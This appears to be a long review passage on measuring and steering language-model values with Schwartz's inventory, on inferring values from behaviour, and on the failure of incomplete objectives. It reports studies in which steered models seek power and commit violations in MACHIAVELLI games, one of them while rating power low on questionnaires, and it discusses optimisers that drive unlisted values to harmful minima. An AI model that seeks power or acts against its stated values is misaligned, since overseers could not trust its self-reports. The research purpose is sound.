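Suppose the target is 1 for benevolence and −1 for power, and the other values don't change. A reply that scores 0.5 and 0 is at a squared distance of 1.25, while one that scores 1 and −0.5 is at 0.25, so training would favour the second. Value FULCRA, by Jing Yao and colleagues (2024), was an early project of this kind. Kim and colleagues describe it as mapping a model's behaviour to coordinates that researchers can use for steering. The squared distance treats all ten values as equally important, so a developer who cares more about benevolence than about hedonism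 has to add weights, which the inventory doesn't supply.

### Steering with prompts

The easiest way to steer a model is to tell it which value to express. Abbo and Belpaeme had a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues, first with a neutral prompt and then with an instruction to align the reply with a named value. Their classifier found self-direction in 37 per cent of the resulting dialogues with the neutral prompt and in 84 per cent with the instruction. Conformity rose only from 41 to 51 per cent.

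The classifier from the accuracy test also scored these results, and its accuracy for self-direction was only 0.52. A reply could also score well by mentioning independence without helping the other person make their own decision. The experiment shows that the instruction changed the text in a way the classifier could detect, but not that the replies put the value into practice.

Kim and colleagues steered ten models on 500 questions, with instructions ranging from strongly rejecting a value to strongly holding it. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when told to reject a value. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed the most, and the researchers could make them strongly reject benevolence and universalism. Claude's resistance may be a limitation for a company that wants to adapt a model to different users, but it is an advantage when someone is trying to make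 the model callous. Gemma 3 was also the judge in this experiment, so its own high score may be less reliable.

Conformity was again hard to change. When the researchers asked for two similar values at once, the effects roughly added up, but with opposing values the models tended to favour one and neglect the other. With five values, the result depended mostly on the one the prompt emphasised most. A model given a detailed ten-value profile might therefore express little more than the highest-rated value in it.

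Profiles can still help a model predict opinions. The team built profiles for 22 American demographic groups from 5 per cent of a survey dataset, then had three models predict each group's most common answers. Average accuracy rose from 56.6 to 59.1 per cent for Qwen3, from 51.2 to 55.7 for Phi-4 and from 56.8 to 59.1 for GLM-4. But the comparison prompt contained only the group's name, while the profile contained information from the group's answers. Some of the improvement may come from that extra information rather than from expressing it as values.

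### Value vectors inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected models' replies to 26,334 questions from real conversations. For each of Schwartz's values, GPT-4o-mini separated the replies that expressed it from those that didn't. The value vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

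*v* = mean(expressed) − mean(not expressed).

To steer the model, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations at one layer as it generated text. They made two versions of each vector, one from replies to a prompt that told the model to prioritise the value, and one from replies generated without such a prompt.

On the PVQ in English, steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's ratings for the steered value by an average of 2.44 points with the prompted vectors and 1.86 with the unprompted ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. When the model answered the same kind of question in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10, the increases were 1.12 and 1.03. The prompted vectors thus moved the ratings by 49 per cent of the available range and the free-answer scores by 11 per cent. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since GPT-4o may avoid extreme scores, but the difference is large.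 The researchers also chose the layer that worked best on the PVQ, which favours the questionnaire.

Vectors extracted from English text also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they can't depend only on English words. Han and colleagues then isolated the direction shared by the two versions of each vector. On a two-dimensional map, these ten shared directions grouped into Schwartz's four higher-order values. So Qwen seems to represent related values in similar ways even when it isn't answering a questionnaire.

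When the researchers steered towards achievement with the prompted vector, common words in the replies included "achievement", "growth" and "goals". With the unprompted vector, they included "work" and "project", and the replies were more varied. A model told to value achievement apparently tends to talk about achievement, which would raise a classifier's score without necessarily making the advice more ambitious.

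### Fine-tuning on 594 descriptions

Nie and colleagues tested whether training a language model on questionnaire answers affects its judgments about particular situations. They wrote 594 descriptions of Schwartz's values (one for achievement is about aiming high and working to get there) and combined them with differently worded instructions to get 16,000 examples. They first recorded how each model normally rated the descriptions. To lower one value, they changed all the ratings for that value to 1, left the rest unchanged, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They trained a control model in the same way on the unchanged ratings.

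The test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a woman who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a friend. GPT-4o labelled the value at stake as security and noted that someone who values security highly would say she did nothing wrong. A model trained to value security less should therefore be more inclined to blame her. Two people checked 290 of these labels and generally found them reasonable.

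The researchers scored changes in the probability of each verdict. They multiplied the change by 1 for the expected verdict, −1 for the opposite verdict and 0.5 for the remaining verdict, then added the results. Suppose the expected verdict is "wrong", and training moves a model from 60 to 50 per cent for "not wrong", from 10 to 15 for "neutral" and from 30 to 35 for "wrong". The gain is 0.10 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.175, or 17.5 per cent, although "not wrong" is still the most likely verdict.

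| Result of lowering a value | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the target value's rating (scale 1–6) | 2.26 | 2.39 | 2.57 |
| Average change in the other values' ratings | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Average gain on the Reddit posts | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |
| Gain for conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Gain for conformity with reworded descriptions | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.0% |

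The ratings changed by similar amounts in all three models, but the effect on the judgments varied greatly. Qwen's average depends heavily on security, where the gain was 61 per cent, and falls to about 9.5 per cent without it. Training to raise a value rather than lower it had much weaker effects, perhaps because most ratings were already high.

The models learned to give conformity low ratings on new questions, but their judgments moved slightly in the wrong direction. This is an example of the gap between stated values and actions that Hua Shen and colleagues studied in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025). Nie and colleagues suspected the wording, because most of the conformity descriptions were about following rules and showing restraint, while other values had more active descriptions. When GPT-4o rewrote them in more active terms, the judgments moved in the intended direction in all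 three models.

Conversely, making the descriptions of universalism less active turned Qwen's 14.6 per cent gain into an 11.8 per cent loss. The rewritten descriptions were meant to express the same value with the same strength, so the effect of training can depend as much on a value's wording as on the value itself.

Fine-tuning on ratings did better than the two alternatives Nie and colleagues tried. Preference training, in which the model learns to favour one statement over its opposite, gave average gains between −3.6 and 1.1 per cent. Adding vectors to the activations gave average gains between −0.8 and 1.2 per cent. Han and colleagues had success with vectors, but they derived theirs from thousands of replies to real questions, while Nie and colleagues used pairs of opposing survey statements. Han and colleagues also measured much of their effect with the PVQ.

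### The value alignment tax

Changing one value can also change others. Chen and Shen (2026) call this a tax on alignment and propose a way to measure it in *VALUE ALIGNMENT TAX*. They built a dataset of 29,568 actions set in everyday scenes from 12 countries. Each action supports or violates one of Schwartz's 56 specific values. They then tried to steer models to strengthen security and to weaken power, hedonism and stimulation. The models rated the actions before and after steering, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for the ten basic values.

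They calculated the correlation between the changes in every pair of values across the samples. If stimulation and hedonism fall together in the same situations, their changes correlate. The overall tax is

nVAT = ‖*R*‖ / √10,

where *R* is the table of correlations and ‖*R*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The tax in four models ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 when prompts contained two, four or eight examples. These figures must exclude each value's correlation with itself, because those ten correlations of 1 would be enough to make the tax at least 1. With them excluded, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values. Chen and Shen describe the shifts as structured, and some pairs of values are more closely linked than others, but the links are weak on average.

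The change in the target value varied much more. Prompts against hedonism produced gains of up to 0.83 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but no more than 0.06 in GPT-4o-mini, and prompts against stimulation moved GPT-4o-mini in the wrong direction. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to value power less. Preference training produced gains of up to 0.125, while supervised fine-tuning stayed between −0.08 and 0.03. The paper's text reports a higher gain for supervised fine-tuning, but its figures show the opposite. The slightly lower tax of supervised fine-tuning isn't much of an advantage if the training barely changed the target.

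Correlated changes also miss some side effects. If training lowered benevolence by the same amount in every scene, that change couldn't correlate with anything, even though the model had become less benevolent. A developer would therefore need both the correlations and Chen and Shen's separate measure, which divides the average change in each non-target value by the change in the target. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, the average change in the other values' ratings was between 7 and 23 per cent of the change in the target.

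More fundamentally, researchers disagree about whether side effects are bad. Chen and Shen treat any coordinated change as a drawback because it makes steering less precise. But Schwartz's theory predicts that someone who comes to care more about power will tend to care less about benevolence, and Yehudai and colleagues treat the same kind of pattern as evidence that a model resembles people. A model can't both keep its values independent, which is better for correcting a specific fault, and follow the human pattern, which is better for simulating a person.

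### Have these methods changed what models do?

Most of the outcomes so far are ratings, verdicts on other people's behaviour, or text scored by another model. Yehudai and colleagues also tested whether values are associated with the same behaviours in prompted models as in people. They calculated how each value correlated with each behaviour in a model's answers, then compared the pattern with published human results. The average agreement over five tests ranged from 0.46 to 0.68, depending on the model.

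However, much of this behaviour is self-reported. One questionnaire asks how often the respondent does various everyday things, which a language model does not do. The charity game is a better test because players choose between their own interests and contributing to a good cause, although the model had no real money at stake. In that game, the model's agreement with people ranged from 0.59 to 0.88.

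The team also replaced the description of a value with a completed PVQ, so the model had to infer the person's values from the ratings. Average agreement with the human patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42. One model did as well as before, but another's agreement fell to 0.17. This is a problem for using questionnaire scores as a prior, since some models make poor use of the scores even when they can play a character from a plain description.

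The strongest evidence of changed behavior comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which a model can lie, harm others or seek power to reach its goals. When Nie and colleagues trained their three models to value achievement less, game scores fell by 9.6 points for Falcon, 3.1 for Llama and 7.3 for Qwen, and the models committed fewer ethical violations. The control model had the same kind of training, and general ability tests showed no serious decline, so worse play probably doesn't fully explain the drop in violations.

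Lowering power had no such consistent effect. Qwen's game score rose while the other two fell, and Llama sought more power and committed more violations. Nie and colleagues point out that their descriptions of power are mostly about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the games record power-seeking and the harm it does. Han and colleagues had more success with their vectors in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where steering towards power increased power-seeking and violations in the games, and steering towards benevolence reduced both.

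These results cover only three of the ten values, and choices in a game harm no real people. They show that methods based on Schwartz's list can sometimes change a series of choices as well as a set of ratings. But given Llama's response to the training on power, developers who want a model to seek less power should test it in situations where it could gain power, because it may rate power low on a questionnaire even though training has made it seek more.

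## Whether value scores predict conduct and whether conduct reveals values

People, like language models, can act in ways that don't match their value ratings. This matters for value learning because a system that uses someone's questionnaire scores as its prior needs the scores to be related to what the person will do, and a system that learns from choices needs those choices to reveal what the person values.

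### Value scores and self-reported behaviour

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's value scores with how often they did everyday things that express each value, such as lending things to neighbours. Scores for stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Scores for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and those for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

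The weak result for benevolence is a problem because most people rank that value near the top. Social pressure is a likely reason for it. Even people who care little about benevolence will usually lend a neighbour a ladder when asked, whereas nobody is expected to take up parachuting. The psychologist Ronald Fischer (2017), in *From Values to Behavior and from Behavior to Values*, likewise concludes that values mainly relate to behaviour when there are few outside constraints.

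Lending the ladder may also conflict with another value, such as control over one's possessions. *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2017) studied such trade-offs with 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States, who rated their own behaviour and a partner's. The nineteen values were distinct from one another, as were the nineteen matching kinds of behaviour, whether people rated themselves or their partners. On this account, a system that predicts whether someone will help needs both their score for benevolence and a measure of how much they care about whatever they would give up by helping.

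Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describe the relations between values and behaviour as usually weak to moderate, but propose that they are stronger among people who consider the value important. If so, a person's top values predict their behaviour better than differences among the values they care little about.

### Which questionnaire predicts best?

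Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, gave seven value measures to 271 psychology students at Cardiff University. They had to drop four because Inglehart's short measure, Allport and Vernon's Study of Values, and a questionnaire based on Hofstede's dimensions were too unreliable, and the scores from Rokeach's survey overlapped too much to serve as separate predictors.

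The remaining measures were the PVQ-RR, which measures Schwartz's nineteen values, the Basic Value Survey, which measures six broader ones, and a task in which students divided points between themselves and a stranger. The table shows the share of the variation in two kinds of self-reported behaviour that each measure accounted for, adjusted for the number of scores in the measure.

| Measure | Helping others | Environmental behaviour |
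|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR | 14% | 23% |
| Basic Value Survey | 6% | 8% |
| Dividing points | Under 1% | 2% |

The PVQ-RR did best, but it has 57 items and the Basic Value Survey has only 18. Longer questionnaires tend to be more reliable, so the result doesn't establish that Schwartz's theory is better than its rival.

The highest single correlation was 0.48, between valuing nature and environmental behaviour such as turning off unused lights. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so differences in this value account for 23 per cent of the differences in behaviour. The rest is due to everything else, including measurement error. Knowing a student's nature score improves a prediction of that student's behaviour only modestly. A guess that everyone is average would typically be off by about 0.63 points on the five-point behaviour scale, and a guess based on the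 nature score by about 0.55. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 66 per cent of the students who value nature more than average also act on it more than average, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

All nineteen values together accounted for no more of the variation in environmental behaviour than the nature score did alone. The full list was more useful for helping, where the strongest single correlation was 0.29, or 8 per cent of the variation. Oddly, that correlation was also with valuing nature. Helping correlated at only 0.17 with caring for one's own group and at 0.16 with valuing power over people. Hanel and colleagues appear to have used raw scores instead of centred ones, so students who tend to agree with everything would score high on both power and helping.

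### Observers, games and money

The students in Cardiff reported their own behaviour, which may have inflated the correlations. People like to appear consistent, and someone who has just claimed to care about nature may remember turning off the lights more often than they did. Fischer notes that Bardi and Schwartz found weaker correlations when other people rated the behaviour. But observers can't see some behaviour, such as studying late at night, and partners and friends often share the values of the person they are rating.

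Intentions aren't a good substitute for behaviour either. Fischer cites a review of 47 experimental tests in which the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.18, and another analysis in which 46 per cent of 3,899 people failed to do what they had intended.

The best evidence would be a meta-analysis of values and observed behaviour, but Fischer reports that he and a colleague tried to review the subject and found enough studies to analyse only attitudes. The nearest substitute is *Personality traits and personal values*, which combines 60 studies of Schwartz's values and the five main personality traits. It found consistent relationships that were "not generally large". Traits describe how people tend to behave, so this is indirect evidence about conduct, and most of it probably comes from questionnaires.

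Economic games are the main exception. *Values and Behavior* (Roccas and Sagiv, 2017) cites a study in which people who valued benevolence contributed more money in a game where private and shared interests conflict. Researchers in Turkey gave 1,099 people the MFQ-2, which measures moral foundations, and a questionnaire based on Curry's seven kinds of cooperation. The same people also played two games. In the public goods game, players could keep their money or put it into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. In the dictator game, players decided how much of their money to give to someone else.

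The MFQ-2's six foundations correlated with the amounts people gave at no higher than 0.09, which is less than 1 per cent of the variation. For Curry's seven scales the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.22, or up to about 5 per cent. But across eight outcomes, which included giving as well as religiosity, political views and reasoning tests, the MFQ-2 accounted for 12 per cent of the variation on average and Curry's questionnaire for only 5. An inventory can therefore predict people's opinions better than another does and still predict their giving less well.

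Both games are about cooperation, which favours Curry's scales. Purity has no obvious bearing on how to divide money with a stranger, and a test involving food or funerals might have produced different results. The stakes were also low, because the researchers paid game winnings to only two participants, chosen at random, and their partners.

Another reason for the low correlations is that each game records a single decision. The Cardiff helping scale averages 20 kinds of behaviour and has an alpha of 0.84, which implies an average correlation of 0.21 between any two of them. A value that correlates 0.29 with the 20-item average would then correlate only about 0.14 with a typical item. So even if the scores were equally good in both studies, we should expect them to predict how someone behaves over a year better than what they do on one occasion. This suits a system that plans for someone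 over a long period, but not one that has to predict a single choice, such as what they will order tonight.

### How a system works back from choices to values

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from conduct, so it avoids the problem of self-reports. It has four steps:

1. The designer describes the situations a person may face, the available actions and what each action leads to.
2. The system records what the person does.
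3. The designer assumes how people get from goals to actions, for example that they usually choose the best option but sometimes slip.
4. The system searches for a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a score, that makes the recorded actions likely.

The third step is easy to overlook. Suppose a diner chooses between curry, which is worth *C* to her, and steak, which is worth *S*. A common assumption is that

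P(curry) = e^(β*C*) / (e^(β*C*) + e^(β*S*)),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better dish. If she orders the curry four times out of five, then β(*C* − *S*) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The record determines only this product. If β is 1, the curry is worth 1.39 more to her than the steak, and if β is 2, it is worth 0.69 more. If β is −1, the steak is worth 1.39 more, and she has a strange tendency to order the dish she likes less. Nobody would believe this, but her orders fit it perfectly.

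Realistic mistakes cause the same difficulty. Take the dishes from the earlier example, where steak scores 0.9 for pleasure and 0.1 for nature, and curry scores 0.4 and 0.8. The diner orders steak, and there are two explanations:

| What she values | Her mistake | Steak, as she sees it | Curry, as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure 0.7, nature 0.3 | None | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Pleasure 0.3, nature 0.7 | She thinks the steak scores 0.8 for nature | 0.83 | 0.68 |

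Both explanations predict that she will choose the steak, but the right way to help her depends on which is true. If she values pleasure more, an assistant should book a steakhouse. If she is mistaken about the farm, it should tell her the truth about it, because by her own values the steak is really worth 0.34, half as much as the curry.

### Why more observation doesn't settle it

The assistant could tell her about the farm and see whether she switches to curry. If she does, this supports the second explanation, provided she believed the assistant and didn't switch just to please it. Interpreting each new observation requires a similar assumption.

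Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that conduct alone does not determine a person's values, even if a system knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They split this conduct into a reward function *R*, which represents the person's values, and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) produces the person's conduct. For any reward function, some planner fits, because a planner could ignore the rewards and produce that conduct.

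Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its rewards, and find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and happens to act this way. In another, the person's only goal at every moment is to do what they are doing. The programs for both pairs are hardly longer than a description of the conduct itself.

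Favoring simpler explanations also doesn't separate a sensible pair from its opposite. If (*p*, *R*) fits the behavior, so does (−*p*, −*R*), which describes a person who wants the reverse of everything and fails to get any of it, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program. The diner with β = −1 is a simple example.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. They support this with evidence such as disagreement between cultures about which behaviour is rational. The result about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does assume a reasonable programming language.

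Despite the proof, Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning works well on many well-specified problems, and people infer one another's wishes every day. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation alone, such as beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

One of their examples suggests that how a person reaches a decision could also be evidence of their values. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her goals are opposite in the two cases, but her action is the same. If we could see how she reached the decision, we could tell which goal she had, but only if we knew what the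 steps in her reasoning stood for, which is hard to work out for human brains.

### Could an inventory supply the missing assumption?

Answering a question is also conduct, so asking Alice, or giving the diner a questionnaire, still leaves us inferring values from conduct. The answers help only if we assume that people report their values more or less correctly, and the proof also applies to a person who systematically reports the opposite of their values.

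This assumption has some support. Roccas and Sagiv report that people are very satisfied with their values, with average ratings of 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5, and have almost no wish to change them. People also consider their values closer to their ideal selves than their personality traits are. These findings could help separate values from mistakes, because people generally want to correct their mistakes. They could also mean that people describe themselves flatteringly on questionnaires.

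An inventory can rule out some absurd explanations. Even power, which usually ranks last, averages about 2.4 on the SVS scale from −1 to 7, so most people attach some positive importance to every value on Schwartz's list. A learner that allowed only positive weights for the ten values would exclude the explanation that the diner wants to ruin nature but acts on that wish badly. But both explanations of the steak have positive weights, so this restriction doesn't distinguish between them.

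A diner's questionnaire scores could change what a system should infer from her order. Suppose half of all diners put nature first and half put pleasure first. Those who put nature first order steak by mistake 20 per cent of the time, and those who put pleasure first order it 90 per cent of the time. If she orders steak, the probability that she puts nature first falls to 18 per cent (0.10/0.55). If her questionnaire had already raised that probability from 50 to 80 per cent, it would be 47 per cent after the order. With the same scores, it would be 69 per cent if diners who put nature first ordered steak by mistake 50 per cent of the time instead of 20. The inventory doesn't measure how often people make such mistakes, but in this example the error rate affects the result about as much as her scores do.

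Correlations between values and behaviour can't by themselves show how often people fail to live up to their values. When people who rate nature highly don't act accordingly, they may be failing in this way, or the questionnaire may have measured their values badly. A correlation of 0.48 is compatible with either explanation, so researchers also need an independent way to identify these failures.

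### A prior from mammals and a prior from Schwartz

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay look for a prior in neuroscience instead. They propose that an AI system start with seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven identify in all mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Panksepp and Biven link most of them to particular brain circuits. Care, for example, drives tenderness towards offspring and involves the hormone oxytocin. Sarma and Hay view human values as these mammalian values combined with human cognition and several thousand years of culture, and they expect the system to learn the rest by observing people.

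They argue that a better starting point would let the system learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes. They imagine a household robot that recognises the nutritional value of the family dog but not the family's attachment to it. A robot that expected people to form such attachments might learn about this one without first cooking the dog. They also point out that underlying values can be easier to reconcile than specific wishes. If one friend wants Indian food because they like spice and another wants Italian because they like noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both.

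The proposal includes no experiment. Its follow-ups, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) and *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), repeat the argument about fewer examples, and the earlier one acknowledges major controversies in the fields it draws on. Everyone has all seven systems, so the list alone gives no reason to expect different things from the diner and her brother. It also doesn't account for mistakes. Someone who shouts at a child may be acting on rage while valuing patience, and a learner would be wrong to treat rage as one of that person's values.

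A prior over Schwartz's values would be more specific. It could combine the priorities most people share with the person's own scores, and the circular arrangement of the values would let one choice provide evidence about several of them. Someone would still have to specify which actions serve which values and model people's errors separately. Centred scores might also not be comparable across countries.

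The prior would also go out of date. Roccas and Sagiv report correlations of 0.50 to 0.66 between value scores two years apart. Conduct may be one cause of change. Fischer describes a study of 137 people at a religious festival in southeast Asia, in which values shifted over 11 days from self-centred towards self-transcendent ones. The researchers sampled people at random, so a change in who attended could explain part of the shift. But if taking part in an activity can change what people value, a system that influences what people do may also change the values it is meant to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertising, where a naive system would infer from the resulting purchases that people really like the product.

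The VALUEFLOW experiment with value profiles came close to testing a prior over Schwartz's values, but it concerned the opinions of groups, not the choices of individuals. A more direct test would give two learners the same record of a person's choices and give one of them the person's PVQ scores as well. If the scores are a good prior, that learner should need fewer choices to predict new ones. To test whether it had also learned to tell values from mistakes, researchers would have to correct the person's false beliefs, let the person choose again, and check which learner had predicted the revised choice.

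## What happens when a list of values is used as an objective

A system that uses someone's value scores as a prior can correct them as it sees more of the person's choices. If the scores are its objective, it has no reason to correct them, and any flaw in them becomes part of its goal. Inventories record how important people consider each value, but not how much of one value they would give up for another, and better sampling and translation can't remove that flaw. A list may also omit something people care about.

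### Why importance scores aren't weights

Suppose an assistant is planning a woman's Saturday. Her questionnaire scores are 5 for caring and 4 for security. She could spend three hours with a sick friend or fit locks to four windows. The assistant counts an hour as one unit of caring and a lock as one unit of security, then multiplies the units by her scores. The visit comes to 3 × 5 = 15 and the locks to 4 × 4 = 16, so it recommends the locks.

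Now suppose the assistant uses centred scores, and the woman's average over all values is 3. Caring becomes 2, security becomes 1, and option A scores higher, 6 to 4, although she hasn't changed any of her answers.

The zero point matters because option B contains more units. Adding one point to both scores adds 3 to option A and 4 to option B. Schwartz numbered the PVQ's answers from 1 to 6, and if he had numbered them from 0 to 5, the options would have tied at 12. Similarly, 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. Psychologists can usually ignore the problem, because the choice of zero doesn't affect correlations.

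Someone who rates one value 6 and another 3 on the SVS needn't mean that the first deserves exactly twice the weight of the second, even though the scale seems to have a natural zero, the rating for "not important".

Centring creates a further problem, because it gives a negative weight to any value a person rates below their average. Eight of the nineteen median priorities that Schwartz and Cieciuch found are negative, including protecting nature at −0.11. A system that used these medians as weights would count damage to nature as an improvement, although people had rated protecting nature only slightly below their average.

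AI researchers choose a zero point whenever they convert ratings into scores. Chen and Shen convert ratings from 1 to 5 into scores from −1 to 1, so a 3 becomes 0 and a 5 counts twice as much as a 4. The choice of zero doesn't affect their results, because they subtract a model's scores before steering from its scores afterwards, and the choice cancels out. It would matter if a developer used the converted scores to choose between actions.

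The units are as arbitrary as the zero. If the assistant counted locks in pairs, option B would contain only two units, and option A would win 15 to 8 on the original scores.

To settle the choice, the assistant needs to know her trade-offs. It could ask how many window locks she considers as good as three hours with her friend. If she says five, option A is worth five locks and option B is worth four, so she should visit her friend. This answer doesn't depend on a zero point, and counting the locks in pairs would change both sides equally. The diner's choices between steak, curry and salad provided the same kind of information.

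Trade-offs also change with circumstances. A fifth lock is worth less to her if the house has only four windows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, express this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity of value *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ).

The numerator is how much a person's welfare *U* rises with a little more of value *i*, and the denominator is how much that addition uses of whatever is scarce. Someone who rates security as supremely important may gain little from more of it if their house is already safe. A questionnaire about guiding principles in life isn't designed to detect this.

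### What an omitted value costs

An objective that makes the right trade-offs among the values it lists can still fail because it omits others. Suppose a system divides 9 units of a resource among three values, and welfare is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. An equal split gives a welfare of 3√3, or about 5.20. If the objective lists only the first two values, the system gives each of them 4.5 units and the third nothing, so welfare falls to 2√4.5, or about 4.24.

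How bad this is depends on how the values combine. The table also shows the result when welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of the amounts. In both cases, the objective includes only the terms for the two listed values.

| Units left for the third value | Objective (roots) | Welfare (roots) | Objective (logs) | Welfare (logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
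| 0.01 | 4.24 | 4.34 | 3.01 | −1.60 |
| 0.0001 | 4.24 | 4.25 | 3.01 | −6.20 |

Welfare can fall by at most 18 per cent with square roots, but there is no limit to the loss with logarithms. In the last step of the table, the objective rises by only 0.002 while welfare falls by 4.6, so someone monitoring only the objective would hardly notice any change.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so it ranks the possible splits in the same order as multiplying the three amounts. If one amount is close to zero, the others can't make up for it, though they partly can when the objective is a sum of square roots.

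Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but uses more of a limited resource. They show in their first theorem that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resource to raise one in its objective.

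The minimum might be quite tolerable, so reaching it needn't be a disaster. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For any level of welfare, however low, complete optimisation of any incomplete objective will push welfare down to that level or below if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level of welfare, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is likely when attributes have diminishing returns or rising costs.

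The two examples illustrate the part about falling far enough, although the theorem uses a welfare function that is also defined for negative amounts. With square roots, having none of the third value does only limited harm, while with logarithms a shortage can do unlimited harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Welfare is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, those two end up at 7.07 each, and welfare is 14.1 if the other two can't go below zero. Welfare rises at first, because the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, but later falls. The same happens with any other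 pair of attributes. An early trial of an incomplete list could therefore go well and give false confidence.

The theorem assumes that the attributes compete for the same resource. In the online discussion *On the fragility of values*, one participant objects that things can be plentiful without anyone maximising them. The modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide, though that is nobody's goal. If people need rest to achieve things, a system that pursues achievement will let them rest even if rest isn't on its list. But this protection lasts only as long as the system has no better way to get achievement, such as replacing tired people with machines.

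Correlations on Schwartz's circle don't provide such protection either, because they show only that people who value benevolence also tend to value universalism, not that producing one produces the other.

### Entries that don't belong

Adding an unwanted value to the list often does less harm than leaving out a wanted one. If the objective contains all three values plus a worthless fourth, and all four have square-root returns, the system gives 2.25 units to each. Welfare is then 4.50, compared with 4.24 when one value is missing. With logarithmic returns the difference is much larger, because the loss from the extra entry is limited. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that values are reasonably robust once they have been spelled out in full, and fragile mainly while someone is trying to define them.

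The result changes if the worthless entry has constant returns, as a simple count of paperclips would. If each unit spent on paperclips adds 1 to the objective, the system spends 8.25 of the 9 units on them and 0.25 on each real value, and welfare falls to 1.50.

Entries that people want only as a means to something else can also be dangerous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple example. An agent earns a large reward, *M*, by reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Another state is useful only as a means. If the objective mistakenly awards *M*/20 for each step spent in that state, the agent stays there forever. If *M* is 100, staying earns 5 per step, so pursuing the real goal scores worse whenever each attempt takes more than 20 steps.

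Value inventories contain entries that can be either means or ends. Schwartz's list, for example, includes power through wealth, which some people want for its own sake and others want so that they can look after their families. People's ratings don't show which reason they have. The theorem shows that slightly confusing means with ends can be disastrous, but it covers only one deliberately simple case, so it doesn't show how often such confusion is disastrous.

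### Complexity and fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks these problems would make any short list fail. In Arbital's *Complexity of value*, he argues that an AI system would need a very large amount of information in its goal to do the right thing without learning anything further from people. His thesis is that human values consist of many independent facts, that no simple principle generates them, and that losing a small part of the full specification can destroy most of the value.

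To illustrate the first part, he uses a list from the philosopher William Frankena. It was meant to cover what is good for its own sake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes it as one of the most comprehensive lists of its kind. Frankena's 18 entries, from 1973, come to roughly the following:

- life, consciousness and activity, and also health and strength
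- pleasure and happiness
- truth, and knowledge and wisdom
- beauty, and the experience of it
- virtue, love and friendship, and justice in how good and bad things are distributed
- harmony in one's own life, achievement and power, self-expression, and freedom
- security and peace, novelty and adventure, and a good reputation

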